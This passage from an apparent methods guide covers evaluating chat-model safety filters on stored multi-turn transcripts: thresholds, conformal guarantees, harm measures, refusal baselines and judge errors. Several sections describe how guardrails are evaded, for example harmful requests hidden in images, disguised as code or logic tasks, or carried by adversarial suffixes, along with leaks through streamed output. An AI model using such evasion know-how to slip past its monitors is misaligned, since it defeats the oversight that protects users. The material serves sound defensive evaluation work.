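With 1,000 harmless conversations and a budget of 1 percent, the evaluator sorts the conversations by their highest score and sets the threshold just above the eleventh-highest. If there are no ties, the filter then interrupts ten conversations. The true rate could be from about 0.5 to 1.8 percent, because ten interruptions are too few to estimate it precisely. A much smaller budget requires a larger sample. Even if the filter interrupted none of 3,000 harmless conversations, the evaluator could only conclude that the true rate is probably below 0.1 percent.

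The budget has to specify whether it counts conversations or turns. Any flag interrupts a conversation, so a budget for interrupted conversations gives the same threshold under all three block-propagation rules, while the threshold for a budget of lost turns depends on the rule. If a conversation has 20 independent turns and the budget allows 1 percent of harmless turns to be lost, the filter can wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless turns under turn-only, but only about 0.1 percent under carry-forward.

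The harmless conversations also need to resemble those of real users. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 acted as a guard with fixed instructions and no adjustable threshold. It interrupted none of 208 harmless conversations written by a language model, but 12 of 89 real ones from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. A filter that stayed well below its limit for blocking harmless conversations on synthetic data could greatly exceed that limit in use.

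A shared budget also lets researchers compare filters with different default thresholds. Cognetti and Krishnamachari compared a single gate, which blocked any prompt scoring at least 0.5, with a tiered filter. The tiered filter blocked prompts scoring at least 0.9 and passed those below 0.3. For prompts scoring in between, the chat model wrote a response and Jev checked it.

| Filter | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
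|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Single gate, original threshold | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Tiered, original thresholds | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Single gate, 4% budget | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Tiered, 4% budget | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| Single gate, 10% budget | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| Tiered, 10% budget | 2.1% | 10.0% |

*Jev results on 720 harmful and 250 harmless single prompts. Refusals include those by the chat model itself.*

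At the original thresholds, each filter is better on one measure. Raising the single gate's threshold to 0.765 lowers its refusals to 4.0 percent, and it then answers fewer harmful prompts than the original tiered filter. After retuning, the tiered filter answers about five fewer of the 720 harmful prompts than the single gate at a 4 percent refusal budget, and about two fewer at 10 percent. On prompts held out from the tuning, the two filters performed identically, and the tuned tiered filter no longer checked any responses.

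The study is stronger evidence for comparing filters at matched budgets than for either design. It covers one small chat model and one split of the data, and it counts any response that isn't a refusal as an answer. In a manual check of 40 such answers to harmful prompts, six were safe. The tests used single prompts, so they can't show how either filter would perform over 20 turns.

### A cost ratio

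Another way is to decide how bad a missed harmful response is compared with a false block. If the scores are calibrated, flagging a turn has a lower expected cost than delivering it when the score reaches:

θ = cost of a false block / (cost of a false block + cost of a miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false block, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. With calibrated scores, 0.5 is the right threshold only when both errors are equally bad. This formula is for blocking one turn. Under carry-forward, the user also loses every turn after a false flag, so a false flag at turn 2 of 20 is much worse than one at turn 19.

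For uncalibrated scores, the evaluator can weight harmful answers and false refusals by how bad each is, add them up at every threshold in the sweep, and choose the threshold with the lowest total. The calculation has to use the expected share of harmful traffic, not the share in the test set. In the Jev results, lowering the single gate's threshold from 0.765 to 0.51 prevents 16 harmful answers and adds 15 false refusals, so it looks worthwhile if the two errors are about equally bad.

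Now suppose only 1 percent of 100,000 prompts are harmful and the error rates stay the same. The lower threshold prevents about 22 harmful answers and adds 5,940 false refusals, or about 270 for each harmful answer prevented. XSTest's harmless prompts are deliberately difficult, so ordinary traffic would have fewer false refusals. The share of harmful prompts would still have a large effect on this ratio.

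The measures in the cost function matter as much as their weights. Abdulkadir gave a weight of 0.4 each to successful malware requests and successful jailbreaks, and 0.1 each to delay and to the share of harmless prompts whose responses the classifier labelled harmful. The last measure was meant to stand in for excessive refusal, but blocking more responses tends to lower it. With no other safeguards, it fell from 42 percent without a filter to 22 percent with the filter's threshold at 0.5. A filter that refused every request could therefore score very well. To discourage false blocks, the cost function has to count harmless prompts that got no answer.

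### A guarantee on missed attacks

An evaluator can also choose the threshold so that the filter stops a target share of attacks in time. Conf-Guard, by Zhang and colleagues, does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that calibrates a decision rule on labelled examples.

In their notation, z is a conversation with |z| turns, s(z, t) is its score after turn t, and λ is the threshold. Low scores mean danger, the reverse of the scores used so far. The stopping rule gives the last turn shown to the user:

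τ(z, λ) = min( inf{ t ∈ {1, …, |z|} : s(z, t) ≤ λ } − 1, |z| )

Here "inf" gives the first turn whose score is at or below λ. If no score falls that low, τ equals |z|, so the user sees the whole conversation.

Calibration uses n attack conversations, written Z(1) to Z(n). Each has a label τ*, the last turn the service can show before a harmful response. If the first harmful response is at turn 4, τ* is 3. If there is none, τ* is the length of the conversation. For a target share γ, the threshold is:

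λ̂(γ) = inf{ λ ∈ [−∞, ∞] : (1/n) × Σ 1[τ(Z(i), λ) ≤ τ*(i)] ≥ ((n + 1)/n) × γ }

The sum runs over the n attacks, and the term 1[…] equals 1 if the guard stops attack i in time and 0 otherwise. The formula therefore gives the least cautious threshold at which the guard stops at least (n + 1)γ of the n attacks in time.

The theorem concerns a new attack, Z(n+1). Let γ be between 0 and 1. If the n + 1 pairs (Z(1), τ*(1)), …, (Z(n+1), τ*(n+1)) are exchangeable, and s was chosen independently of them, then:

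P( τ(Z(n+1), λ̂(γ)) ≤ τ*(n+1) ) ≥ γ

An invented example shows why this works. Higher scores again mean more danger. An attack's critical score is the highest score it reaches up to and including its first harmful response. The guard stops the attack in time if the threshold is at or below the critical score. In the running example, the critical score is 0.62.

Suppose nine calibration attacks have critical scores of 0.97, 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.74, 0.62, 0.41 and 0.15, and the target is 80 percent. The guard must stop (9 + 1) × 0.8, or eight, of the nine, so the threshold is the eighth-highest score, 0.41. A tenth attack from the same source is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. The guard misses it only if it ranks ninth or tenth, so the guard has an 80 percent chance of stopping it.

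By the same reasoning, for a target γ below 100 percent, the evaluator needs at least γ/(1 − γ) attacks to calibrate a useful threshold, which is 19 attacks for 95 percent and 99 for 99 percent. With fewer, no finite threshold satisfies the formula, and the guard can meet the target only by blocking every answer.

The theorem's probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new attacks. With 60 calibration attacks and a 95 percent target, the true share of attacks stopped in time would typically differ by about three points from one calibration set to another, so some sets would give a guard that stops less than 95 percent.

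### What exchangeability requires

Conversations are exchangeable if reordering them would not change their joint probability, so the new attack differs from the calibration attacks only by chance. Zhang and colleagues give the example of choosing attackers at random from a fixed pool and asking each to do their best. The turns within a conversation don't have to be exchangeable, so an attacker can adapt from one message to the next.

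The assumption fails when new attacks come from a different source than the calibration attacks. Zhang and colleagues calibrated Conf-Guard on ten attack strategies and tested it on three others. The guarantee held in most cases but not all, and one failure involved the classifier LlamaPromptGuard-2. If an evaluator calibrates on attacks by one simulated user, the guarantee therefore covers further attacks by that simulated user but not attacks by people who develop new methods.

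The guarantee also counts attacks that the chat model refuses. On one dataset with human-written attacks and a chat model with its normal safety behaviour, the attack success rate was at most about 51 percent at every guard setting, because the model refused the rest. A guarantee of 45 percent on that dataset would require no filter.

### What the guarantee costs in false blocks

The theorem doesn't limit false blocks, which depend on how well the score separates attacks from harmless conversations. Zhang and colleagues built their scores from existing classifiers and a measure of how unusual each turn is compared with a reference set of harmless turns. For each dataset, they used separate validation conversations to choose the version of Conf-Guard that let the fewest attacks through at a 5 percent false-refusal rate. That rate is measured over whole harmless conversations, so it already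 includes errors that build up over turns.

| Attacks and harmless conversations | Attacks that succeed, best single classifier | Attacks that succeed, Conf-Guard | Guaranteed share stopped, across six classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written attacks, real WildChat conversations | 56.2% | 47.2% | 18.5–55% |
| Both generated with Gemini models | 13.0% | 12.5% | 24–85.5% |
| Both generated with GPT models | 3.8% | 3.4% | 89.5–97% |

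*Results at a 5 percent false-refusal rate when the guard checks each response before delivery. The chat model had instructions to comply with the attacks. The last column shows the guarantee available when Conf-Guard uses each classifier.*

With any of the six classifiers, a service could guarantee stopping at least 89.5 percent of attacks in the GPT-generated conversations. For the human-written attacks, the guarantee ranged from 18.5 to 55 percent, depending on the classifier. To guarantee stopping 95 percent of the human-written attacks, a service would have to interrupt far more than 5 percent of harmless conversations.

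Conf-Guard improved on the best single classifier by less than a point on the two synthetic datasets shown. It gained nine points on the human-written attacks, but that amounts to eight of 89 test attacks. Part of that gain might also come from the data's sources, because the unusualness measure used WildChat conversations as its reference and the harmless test conversations came from WildChat too, while the attacks came from another collection. A turn could therefore look unusual because of its source rather than because it was dangerous.

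### Choosing on one set of transcripts and reporting on another

A threshold chosen on the final transcripts will usually look better than it is, because the sweep picks the value that happens to suit those transcripts. Cognetti and Krishnamachari tuned their filters on 60 percent of the prompts with a refusal budget of 10 percent, and both filters refused 14 percent of the harmless prompts in the remaining 40 percent. With 14 refusals out of about 100 prompts, chance alone could explain the excess, but a service that had promised 10 percent would still have exceeded its budget.

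The best threshold also depends on the measure. F1 for recognising harmful prompts was highest at a threshold of 0.60. A similar measure that weighted harmful and harmless prompts equally and included the chat model's own refusals was highest at 0.74. An evaluator who can choose the threshold and the measure after seeing the results can use either choice to make the filter look good.

The safest approach is to split the conversations before the sweep, choose the threshold on one part and report results only on the other. Zhang and colleagues, for example, kept separate sets for the reference turns, calibration, the choice of score and the final test. All turns of a conversation belong in the same part, as do conversations generated from the same scenario or template, because near-copies in both parts would make the test too easy.

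For their comparisons at a 5 percent false-refusal rate, Zhang and colleagues still used the test conversations to find the threshold γ. That is a reasonable way to compare classifiers, but for a real guard they advise fixing γ in advance according to how much risk the service can accept.

Later changes to the classifier, the text it reads or how the evaluator combines the scores can make the chosen threshold wrong, so the evaluator must recalibrate after any of them. A test set that has already influenced one of these choices can no longer give an independent result.

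## Measuring what the filter let through

Once the threshold is set, each stored turn is labelled as blocked or delivered and as harmful or harmless. An evaluator can summarise these labels in several ways, and the choice of summary can change which of two filters looks safer.

### Five measures of the same transcripts

This example uses ten invented conversations of five turns each. In six, only the responses from turn 3 onwards are harmful. The other four are harmless throughout, so there are 18 harmful turns and 32 harmless ones. Two filters process the transcripts using the carry-forward rule. Filter A first flags turn 4 in all six harmful conversations and flags nothing in the others. Filter B first flags turn 2 in three of the harmful conversations and in one harmless conversation.

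| Measure | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Turns blocked | 12 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| Conversations with any delivered harm | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Harmful turns delivered before the first block | 6 | 0 |
| Harmful turns delivered in conversations never blocked | 0 | 9 |
| Average turn of first block | 4 | 2 |
| Harmless turns lost | 0 of 32 | 7 of 32 |

*Invented example: two filters on the same ten conversations. The fourth row completes the third, which covers only blocked conversations.*

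Filter B lets harmful responses through in half as many conversations as Filter A, but it lets through more of them in total, 9 against 6. If one harmful response is enough to do the damage, as with instructions for a weapon, the share of conversations with at least one is the better main measure. Zhang and colleagues measured attack success this way for Conf-Guard. If the damage grows with repetition, as it might with biased remarks, the total number of harmful responses matters more.

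The share of turns blocked measures how active a filter is, not whether it blocked the right turns. The average turn of first block leaves out every conversation that the filter never blocked, so Filter B's average of 2 looks excellent even though it missed half of the harmful conversations. The mean trigger turn in the HRGuard results also covers only triggered dialogues. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* recommends reporting the median and 90th percentile alongside the average, plus the share of risky conversations never detected. Shen and colleagues avoided the problem in their TurnGate tests by counting late and missing blocks together.

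Lost harmless turns are also hard to count, because some blocks in a harmless conversation do not stop the user from getting what they need. *TACT-Bench* examined two guards that check AI agents' actions. One of them, Policy-Guard, blocked at least one action in 24.7 percent of 1,242 benign episodes. Of the 374 actions it blocked, 52 were not authorised by the task, and another 175 went through later, for example after the user confirmed them. The remaining 147 were authorised actions that the guard never approved. They occurred in 101 episodes (8.1 percent), all but one of which failed. The false-block rate could therefore be 24.7 or 8.1 percent, depending on whether one counts every episode with an interruption or only those in which the user lost something they needed.

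### The denominator

The share of delivered turns that are harmful can rise even when a filter reduces the number of harmful turns delivered. Suppose 100 of 1,000 turns are harmful, and a filter blocks 600 turns, 50 of them harmful. The number of harmful turns delivered falls from 100 to 50, but the harm rate among delivered turns rises from 10 to 12.5 percent, because the filter removed a larger share of the harmless turns than of the harmful ones. With all 1,000 turns as the denominator, the rate falls from 10 to 5 percent.

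The harm rate among delivered turns measures only the harm that remains after filtering. It can help someone judge how far to trust a response that passed, but it can't show how much harm the filter prevented.

Under carry-forward, the problem gets worse over the conversation, because every late turn that passes comes from a conversation with no earlier flag. Suppose that half of 100 conversations contain no harmful responses but have alarming vocabulary, which gives each turn a 50 percent chance of a flag. The other half never trigger the classifier, and each response has a 10 percent chance of being harmful. At turn 1, the filter delivers about 75 responses, of which 5 (6.7 percent) are harmful. By turn 5, it has blocked nearly all of the alarming conversations and delivers about 52 responses, of which 5 (9.7 percent) are harmful. The chat model seems to get worse as conversations go on,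 although its behaviour is the same at every turn.

Filtering is especially likely to bias evaluations that score a single late response. Peart and colleagues scored responses at turn 21. If an evaluator filtered those transcripts and dropped every conversation with an earlier block, the results would cover only users whose first messages didn't trigger the filter. The evaluator has to keep the blocked conversations in the denominator and record their outcome as "blocked before turn 21".

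### Two events that compete to come first

A survival curve shows the share of conversations in which some event has not yet happened. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses one to test how long chat models stay safe. The event is the first turn whose safety score falls below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3, and each conversation lasts at most ten turns. If n(u) conversations are still safe before turn u and d(u) of them fail at that turn, the curve is:

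S(t) = product over u ≤ t of (1 − d(u)/n(u))

The fraction d(u)/n(u) is the hazard, the chance that a conversation fails at that point if it has not failed before. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) models a similar hazard for AI agents, but over successive attack strategies rather than turns.

SaFeR-Steer's curve has no event for an external block. A filter adds one, and under carry-forward a blocked conversation can't deliver any more harm, so the evaluator records which event comes first. The event is a first block if the filter blocks the turn, whatever the response contains, and a first delivered harm if it passes a harmful response.

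| Turn | Conversations with neither event yet | First block | First delivered harm | Blocked first, running total | Harm first, running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 88 | 12 | 4 | 22 | 6 |
| 3 | 72 | 16 | 6 | 38 | 12 |
| 4 | 50 | 14 | 6 | 52 | 18 |
| 5 | 30 | 8 | 4 | 60 | 22 |

*Invented example: first events in 100 five-turn conversations.*

By the end, the filter has blocked 60 conversations before any harm, 22 have delivered harm before any block, and 18 have had neither event. The last two columns are the two curves. Both use all 100 conversations as the denominator at every turn, so they don't depend on which conversations survived. The hazard of harm does depend on this, and it climbs from 2 percent at turn 1 to 13 percent at turn 5, although fewer conversations first deliver harm at turn 5 than at turn 4.

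When all conversations have the same length, the curves need only counting. If some runs ended early for an unrelated reason, such as a technical error, the Aalen–Johansen estimator corrects for the missing turns:

H(t) = sum over u ≤ t of S(u − 1) × h(u)/n(u)

h(u) is the number of first delivered harms at turn u, and S(u − 1) is the estimated share of conversations with neither event before that turn. *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data* (2026) uses this estimator as a check in an analysis of liraglutide, a diabetes drug. Its first-event analysis distinguishes nine types of event and counts an event only if no other type came before it.

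A common mistake is to estimate harm with an ordinary survival curve, treating blocked conversations as if they had dropped out of the study. In the example, this gives a harm rate of about 35 percent instead of 22. The higher figure estimates the share of conversations that would deliver harm without the filter, assuming the blocked ones would have turned harmful at the same rate as the rest. Any filter that works violates this assumption, because it blocks the more dangerous conversations.

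An evaluator with raw transcripts doesn't need the assumption. Suppose 25 of the 60 blocked conversations contain a harmful response at or after the block. The unfiltered harm rate is then 22 + 25, or 47 percent. The evaluator can also split the curve for first blocks into one for the 25 blocks that came before any harm was delivered and one for the 35 that interrupted conversations with no harmful response. The curves stop at the first event, so showing how much harm followed requires a separate count of harmful responses.

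### What the filter adds to the model's own refusals

The filter should get credit only for stopping harm that the chat model would otherwise have delivered. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 60 and gives harmful answers to 40. A filter blocks 70 of the requests, including 50 that the model refused. It should get credit for the other 20, which are half of the 40 harmful answers.

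| | Model refuses | Model gives a harmful answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Filter passes | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

*Invented example: 100 harmful requests by what the filter and the model do.*

The filter blocks 70 requests and reduces delivered harm from 40 harmful answers to 20. Blocking 70 requests at random would have stopped 28 of the 40 on average, so this filter is worse than chance at finding the requests that the model answers. Karne's seven monitors, described earlier, also tended to catch requests that the model refused anyway.

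In a live system that checks requests first, the model would never receive the 70 blocked requests and would refuse 10 of the remaining 30. The filter would account for 70 of the 80 refusals, or 87.5 percent. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured the filter's share of refusals in real pipelines. They placed guardrails in front of chat models that accept both text and images, and sent 100 harmful requests in each setting. Each blocked request gets a fixed refusal, so they could count blocks by matching that text exactly. A separate judge counted the model's own refusals among the requests that passed.

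Their main comparison used the text-only guardrail WildGuard and two chat models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. They varied what WildGuard could read.

| What the guardrail read | Guardrail blocks | Model refusals | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder text, with the harmful request in an image | 0 | all | 0% |
| The encoded request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
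| The plain request behind the encoded one | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

*WildGuard's share of all refusals, per 100 harmful requests.*

In the first setting, the attacker turned the request into a picture of text, which WildGuard cannot process. In the second, the attacker disguised the request as a code-completion task or a formal logic problem, and WildGuard received the disguised text. In the third, the evaluators gave WildGuard the original request while the chat model got the disguised one. No real service could do this, because the attacker doesn't send the original.

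An evaluation can create the third setting by accident. Zhang, Guan and colleagues found that a widely used benchmark stores the original request next to the disguised one in the same record, so one wrong field name can cause the mistake. In their tests, it would have made the guardrail appear to lower attack success by 38 to 59 percentage points, when the true reduction was 9 to 20. They did not find a published result inflated in this way. Stored transcripts carry the same risk if the log includes the simulated user's hidden goal.

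Zhang, Guan and colleagues point out that the guardrail's share of refusals still doesn't measure prevented harm. Their results for undisguised requests show how much the two can differ.

| Guardrail | Chat model | Requests blocked | Harmful answers without guardrail | Harmful answers with guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | InternVL3-8B | 81 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Pixtral-12B | 81 | 45 | 9 |
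| WildGuard | InternVL3-8B | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| WildGuard | Pixtral-12B | 100 | 45 | 0 |

*Results per 100 plain text requests, from Zhang, Guan and colleagues.*

Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 requests to InternVL3 with no measurable reduction in harm, because InternVL3 refused most of them without the filter. Blocking the same 81 requests to Pixtral prevented 36 harmful answers. A block rate measured with one chat model therefore can't be used to predict the filter's benefit for another.

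Subtracting refusals from the total doesn't give the number of harmful answers either, so the evaluator needs to label harm separately. Across 5,000 responses in these experiments, the harm judge and the refusal judge both flagged 259, typically because the model refused and then partly answered. Other responses were neither refusals nor harmful.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that block rates can overstate or understate how much a safeguard reduces harm. They tested seven safeguards around the chat model Vicuna-7B with 100 harmful requests. A probe that reads the model's internal activity blocked 89 percent of the plain requests, but attack success fell only from 7 to 3 percent. A system prompt that encourages refusal would rank below the probe by block rate because it blocks nothing by itself, yet it reduced attack success more, from 32 to 13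 percent, when the attacker added a fixed string of text designed to break the model's safety training.

The same baseline matters for harmless requests. Without any safeguard, Vicuna refused 8 percent of the harmless requests in a matched set. With a guard model in place, 26 percent got no answer, so the guard model added 18 percentage points.

Some attack datasets don't distinguish attempted attacks from successful ones in their labels. *SpecGuard* uses three benchmarks, one of which labels a whole attack conversation as positive even if the chat model's final response is a refusal. A high detection rate on that benchmark shows that a method recognises attacks, including some that may have done no harm.

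Adding safeguards one at a time can separate their effects, but the effect measured for each depends on the order. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the paper on Anthropic's earlier two-classifier system, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) replayed a sample of prompts from human attackers. Attack success was about 16 percent for a model without safety training and 14 percent with it. Adding an input classifier lowered it to 2 percent, and then adding an output classifier lowered it to 0.5 percent. Attacks that both classifiers would have stopped are counted under the input classifier because it was added first, so the last step understates what the output classifier could do alone. An evaluator who has stored separate query and response scores can count those attacks directly.

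### When the judge refuses to judge

Harm judges built on safety-trained models sometimes decline to label a response. In the experiments by Alotaibi and Ahmed, the main judge did this for 240 of 8,003 responses. Evaluation software that treats a judge's refusal as "not harmful", which is an easy default, would have counted all 240 as harmless. A second judge labelled 167 of them harmful.

The missing labels were concentrated in the strongest attack, where the default would have lowered the measured attack success rate by 7 to 9 points for most safeguards. With no safeguard, the rate would have fallen from 74 percent to 66. With the guard model, it would have stayed at 3 percent, because that model blocked almost every request before there was a response to judge. The default would therefore have understated the guard model's benefit by about 8 points.

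One author labelled 197 of these responses without seeing the judges' verdicts and agreed with the second judge on 77 percent of them. That supports the correction, although one annotator's labels are weak evidence. When a second judge isn't available, the evaluator can report the rate twice, once counting all missing labels as harmless and once counting them as harmful.

### Harm shown before the block

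Blocking a response doesn't prevent all of its harm if the service displays text while the model is writing. *Constitutional Classifiers* includes an early test of this. Its automated evaluation used about 10,000 attacks on a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which blocked 96.7 percent of them. When only the output classifier had caught the attack, Sharma, Tong and colleagues cut the response at the token where the classifier's score first crossed the threshold. A language model then compared the text before the cut with an answer from a model without safety training.

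The judge found 117 of the shortened responses harmful, which the paper reports as 1.17 percent of attacks. That denominator includes attacks that the input classifier stopped before the model wrote anything. The paper doesn't say how many attacks only the output classifier caught. If there were 5,000, the classifier was too late in 2.3 percent of them, and if there were 1,000, it was too late in 11.7 percent. The 1.17 percent is a fair estimate of how often the whole system leaked harmful text under such attacks, but it doesn't measure how quickly the output classifier reacts.

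Those 117 cases are in addition to the 3.3 percent of attacks that the system didn't block. Some of the unblocked attacks probably got a refusal or a useless answer, so at most about 4.5 percent of all attacks showed the user something harmful.

Stored responses must be cut where the live service would have stopped them. During the human attacks on an earlier prototype, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response. One participant's report looked like a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on nearly every question, until the team traced it to this error. Cutting stored responses at the flag would have missed those tokens. An evaluator who knows of a delay should include the tokens users would receive during it before judging each response.

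For a conversation, the label "blocked" is replaced by two outcomes, depending on whether the user saw anything harmful from the turn before the block. If they did, the turn counts as delivered harm.

### Safe answers lost to a fixed refusal

Blocking can also remove a response that was better than the refusal replacing it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, tested chat models on 1,100 dangerous medical questions, on topics such as overdoses and covert poisoning. Their judge recorded whether each response was unsafe and scored it for safe helpfulness. A response scored well if it withheld harmful details but still offered appropriate guidance, such as a general safety principle and advice to consult a doctor.

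They then added filters that checked each question and returned a standard refusal if they flagged it.

| Chat model | Filter | Unsafe responses | Safe helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 1.6% | 96.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama Guard 3 | 0.1% | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OpenAI moderation | 1.6% | 50.8 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | None | 61.8% | 37.6 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama Guard 3 | 0.1% | 1.3 |
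| OpenBioLLM-8B | OpenAI moderation | 34.0% | 19.7 |

*Results on 1,100 dangerous medical questions. Safe helpfulness is out of 100.*

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Llama Guard prevented about 16 unsafe responses and replaced nearly all its careful ones. OpenAI's moderation service halved safe helpfulness for this model without lowering the unsafe rate. For OpenBioLLM, a medical model that gave unsafe responses to most questions, the same filters prevented hundreds of unsafe responses and had fewer safe ones to replace.

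The scoring rule made a loss of this size almost inevitable, because a standard refusal earns no points for safe helpfulness. Llama Guard blocked 98.6 percent of the questions, so the average could not exceed 1.4. A refusal that included a poison-control number or advice to see a doctor would presumably have scored higher, so the loss reflects the wording of the standard refusal as much as the blocking itself.

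The same fixed refusals also received nearly full marks for refusal adequacy, although the study's published rules give a bare refusal only half marks. The paper reports two false-block rates for ShieldGemma on 1,000 ordinary clinical questions, 5.3 percent in the main text and 1.3 percent in the appendix, so we can't tell from its results which filter blocks the fewest harmless questions.

A harm label alone would not have shown the loss, because a refusal and a careful answer both count as harmless. An evaluator who expects good responses to dangerous or distressed messages needs a third label for those responses. The evaluator can then report how many of them the filter blocks, alongside the number of harmful ones.

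### How certain the numbers are

Turns from the same conversation tend to be harmful together, so 1,000 turns from 200 conversations contain less information than 1,000 unrelated turns. Suppose 20 percent of the delivered turns are harmful. The standard error would be 1.3 percentage points if the turns were independent, and 2.8 points if each conversation were either harmful throughout or harmless throughout. For most real transcripts, it is somewhere between these two values.

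Resampling whole conversations gives a suitable interval without assuming how turns are related. The evaluator draws 200 conversations at random from the 200, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn conversation keeps all of its turns, scores and labels. The evaluator recalculates the measure, repeats this 1,000 times, and uses the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* recommends this procedure for detection times as well as accuracy. If several conversations come from the same scenario, the evaluator should draw scenarios instead.

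Resampling the conversations to estimate an interval fails when the filter let no harmful ones through in the sample, because every redrawn sample also has none and the interval has no width. With zero harmful conversations out of 200, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent.

To compare two filters, the evaluator applies both to each redrawn sample and records the difference. For a yes-or-no outcome, McNemar's test makes a similar comparison using only the cases where the results differ. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared 300 pairs of attacks, with and without a safeguard that has the model answer several altered copies of each prompt. In 43 pairs the attack succeeded only without the safeguard, and in 15 only with it (p = 0.0003). Treating the two sets as unrelated would give p ≈ 0.01. But the 300 pairs cover 100 requests with three attempts each, so resampling the requests would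 be safer.

If the evaluator only removes turns and reuses the stored labels, delivered harm can't rise, so any difference favours the filter. A significance test of one filter against no filter is therefore pointless. The useful result is the confidence interval for the size of the reduction.

These intervals don't include errors by the harm judge, which can give the same text different labels. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent their judge the same prompt twice, its harm label changed in 4.7 percent of 6,474 pairs. Zhang, Guan and colleagues found 3 to 7 changed verdicts per 100 identical responses from one chat model. Such changes can look like an effect of the filter, as they did for the re-judged transcripts in the HRGuard experiments. To address this, Alotaibi and Ahmed judged each distinct response five times, took the majority label, and used it wherever that exact text appeared.

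Repeated votes can't correct a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient. In tests by Zhang, Guan and colleagues, four judges gave attack success rates that differed by a factor of two to four on the same stored responses, although all four agreed on which condition was safer. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) cites evidence that altering only a judge's prompt can also change the reported harm rate.

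Judge errors matter most when the filter works well. Suppose a judge recognises 90 percent of harmful responses and wrongly marks 2 percent of harmless ones as harmful. If 40 percent of the raw responses are harmful, the judge reports a similar rate, 37 percent. If only 1 percent of delivered responses are harmful, it reports about 2.9 percent, and about two thirds of the responses it marks are harmless. With so few responses marked harmful, people can read them all, and they should also check a sample of those marked harmless.

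A different guardrail classifier may not be independent enough of the filter to serve as the judge, because the two may share many blind spots. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested whether judges could follow an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. Llama Guard and Nemotron, both trained for safety classification, did significantly worse than the other judges, most of which adapted well. If the evaluation uses its own definition of harm, a guardrail classifier may keep applying the one it learned in training. A general-purpose model from a different developer is usually a better judge, once the evaluator has checked its labels against human labels on responses that the filter passed.

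## Comparing the filtered transcript with a live guarded system

The measures so far describe stored conversations that no guard interrupted. What a live service does after the first block determines whether the filtered transcript estimates harm correctly, underestimates it, or could be wrong in either direction.

### When the offline result is exact

Imagine running the same conversation twice, with the same user, chat model and random choices. One run has no guard and the other has a live one. The two runs are identical, word for word, until the guard first fires if three conditions hold:

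- The guard changes nothing before it fires. For example, it doesn't add safety instructions to the system prompt.
- The score for each turn uses only text that existed at that point.
- The user doesn't act differently because they know about the guard.

The user's first query is the same in both runs because nothing has happened yet. The chat model gets the same input, so it writes the same response, and the classifier gives both messages the same scores. If those scores are below the threshold, the user sees the same response in both runs and writes the same second query. The runs keep matching this way until the first flagged turn, f. If the classifier flags the query in that turn, the live model never writes response f, but everything before that response still matches. Real runs make new random choices, so individual conversations will differ, but the rates will match on average.

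Let y(t) be 1 if the response at turn t is harmful and 0 otherwise. The carry-forward rule counts only the harmful responses before the first flag:

carry-forward harm = y(1) + … + y(f − 1)

A live system delivers those same responses, plus some number A of harmful responses after the block:

live harm = y(1) + … + y(f − 1) + A

If the service ends the conversation at the first flag, A is zero and carry-forward is exact. HRGuard's Pregate does this, and Conf-Guard's guarantee assumes it. If the user can continue, A may be greater than zero, so carry-forward gives a lower bound on delivered harm. The whole-dialogue rule also omits harm before the flag, so its figure can be even lower.

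The bound depends on the third condition. Someone who knows about the guard may never make the harmful request, so live harm could be lower than the carry-forward figure. They may instead disguise the request from the first message, which would raise live harm by an amount the stored transcripts can't show.

The turn-only rule gives neither an upper nor a lower bound, because it keeps turns that follow a response a live guard would have blocked. In the running example, a threshold of 0.5 flags turns 3 and 4, and the turn-only rule counts the harmful response at turn 5 as delivered. A live guard would have blocked turn 3, and the conversation could then have continued in several ways.

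| What the user does after the block at turn 3 | Live harm | Carry-forward | Turn-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rephrases, and gets one harmful response | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rephrases, and gets harmful responses at turns 4 and 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

*Invented continuations of the running example: number of harmful responses delivered.*

The stored transcripts also give an upper bound on the share of conversations with any delivered harm. In the earlier example of 100 conversations, 22 delivered harm before any block, and the filter blocked another 60 before any harm. If all 60 of those users gave up, the live rate would be 22 percent. If all of them eventually got a harmful response, it would be 82 percent. Only 25 of the 60 raw conversations contained a harmful response at or after the block. If the other 35 would have stayed harmless in the live system, the range narrows to 22–47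 percent, which is still too wide for most decisions about a service.

Carry-forward has the opposite error for false blocks. It counts every turn after a false flag as lost, although a user who can rephrase may recover some of them. It therefore makes the filter look safer and less useful than it is in a service that lets users continue.

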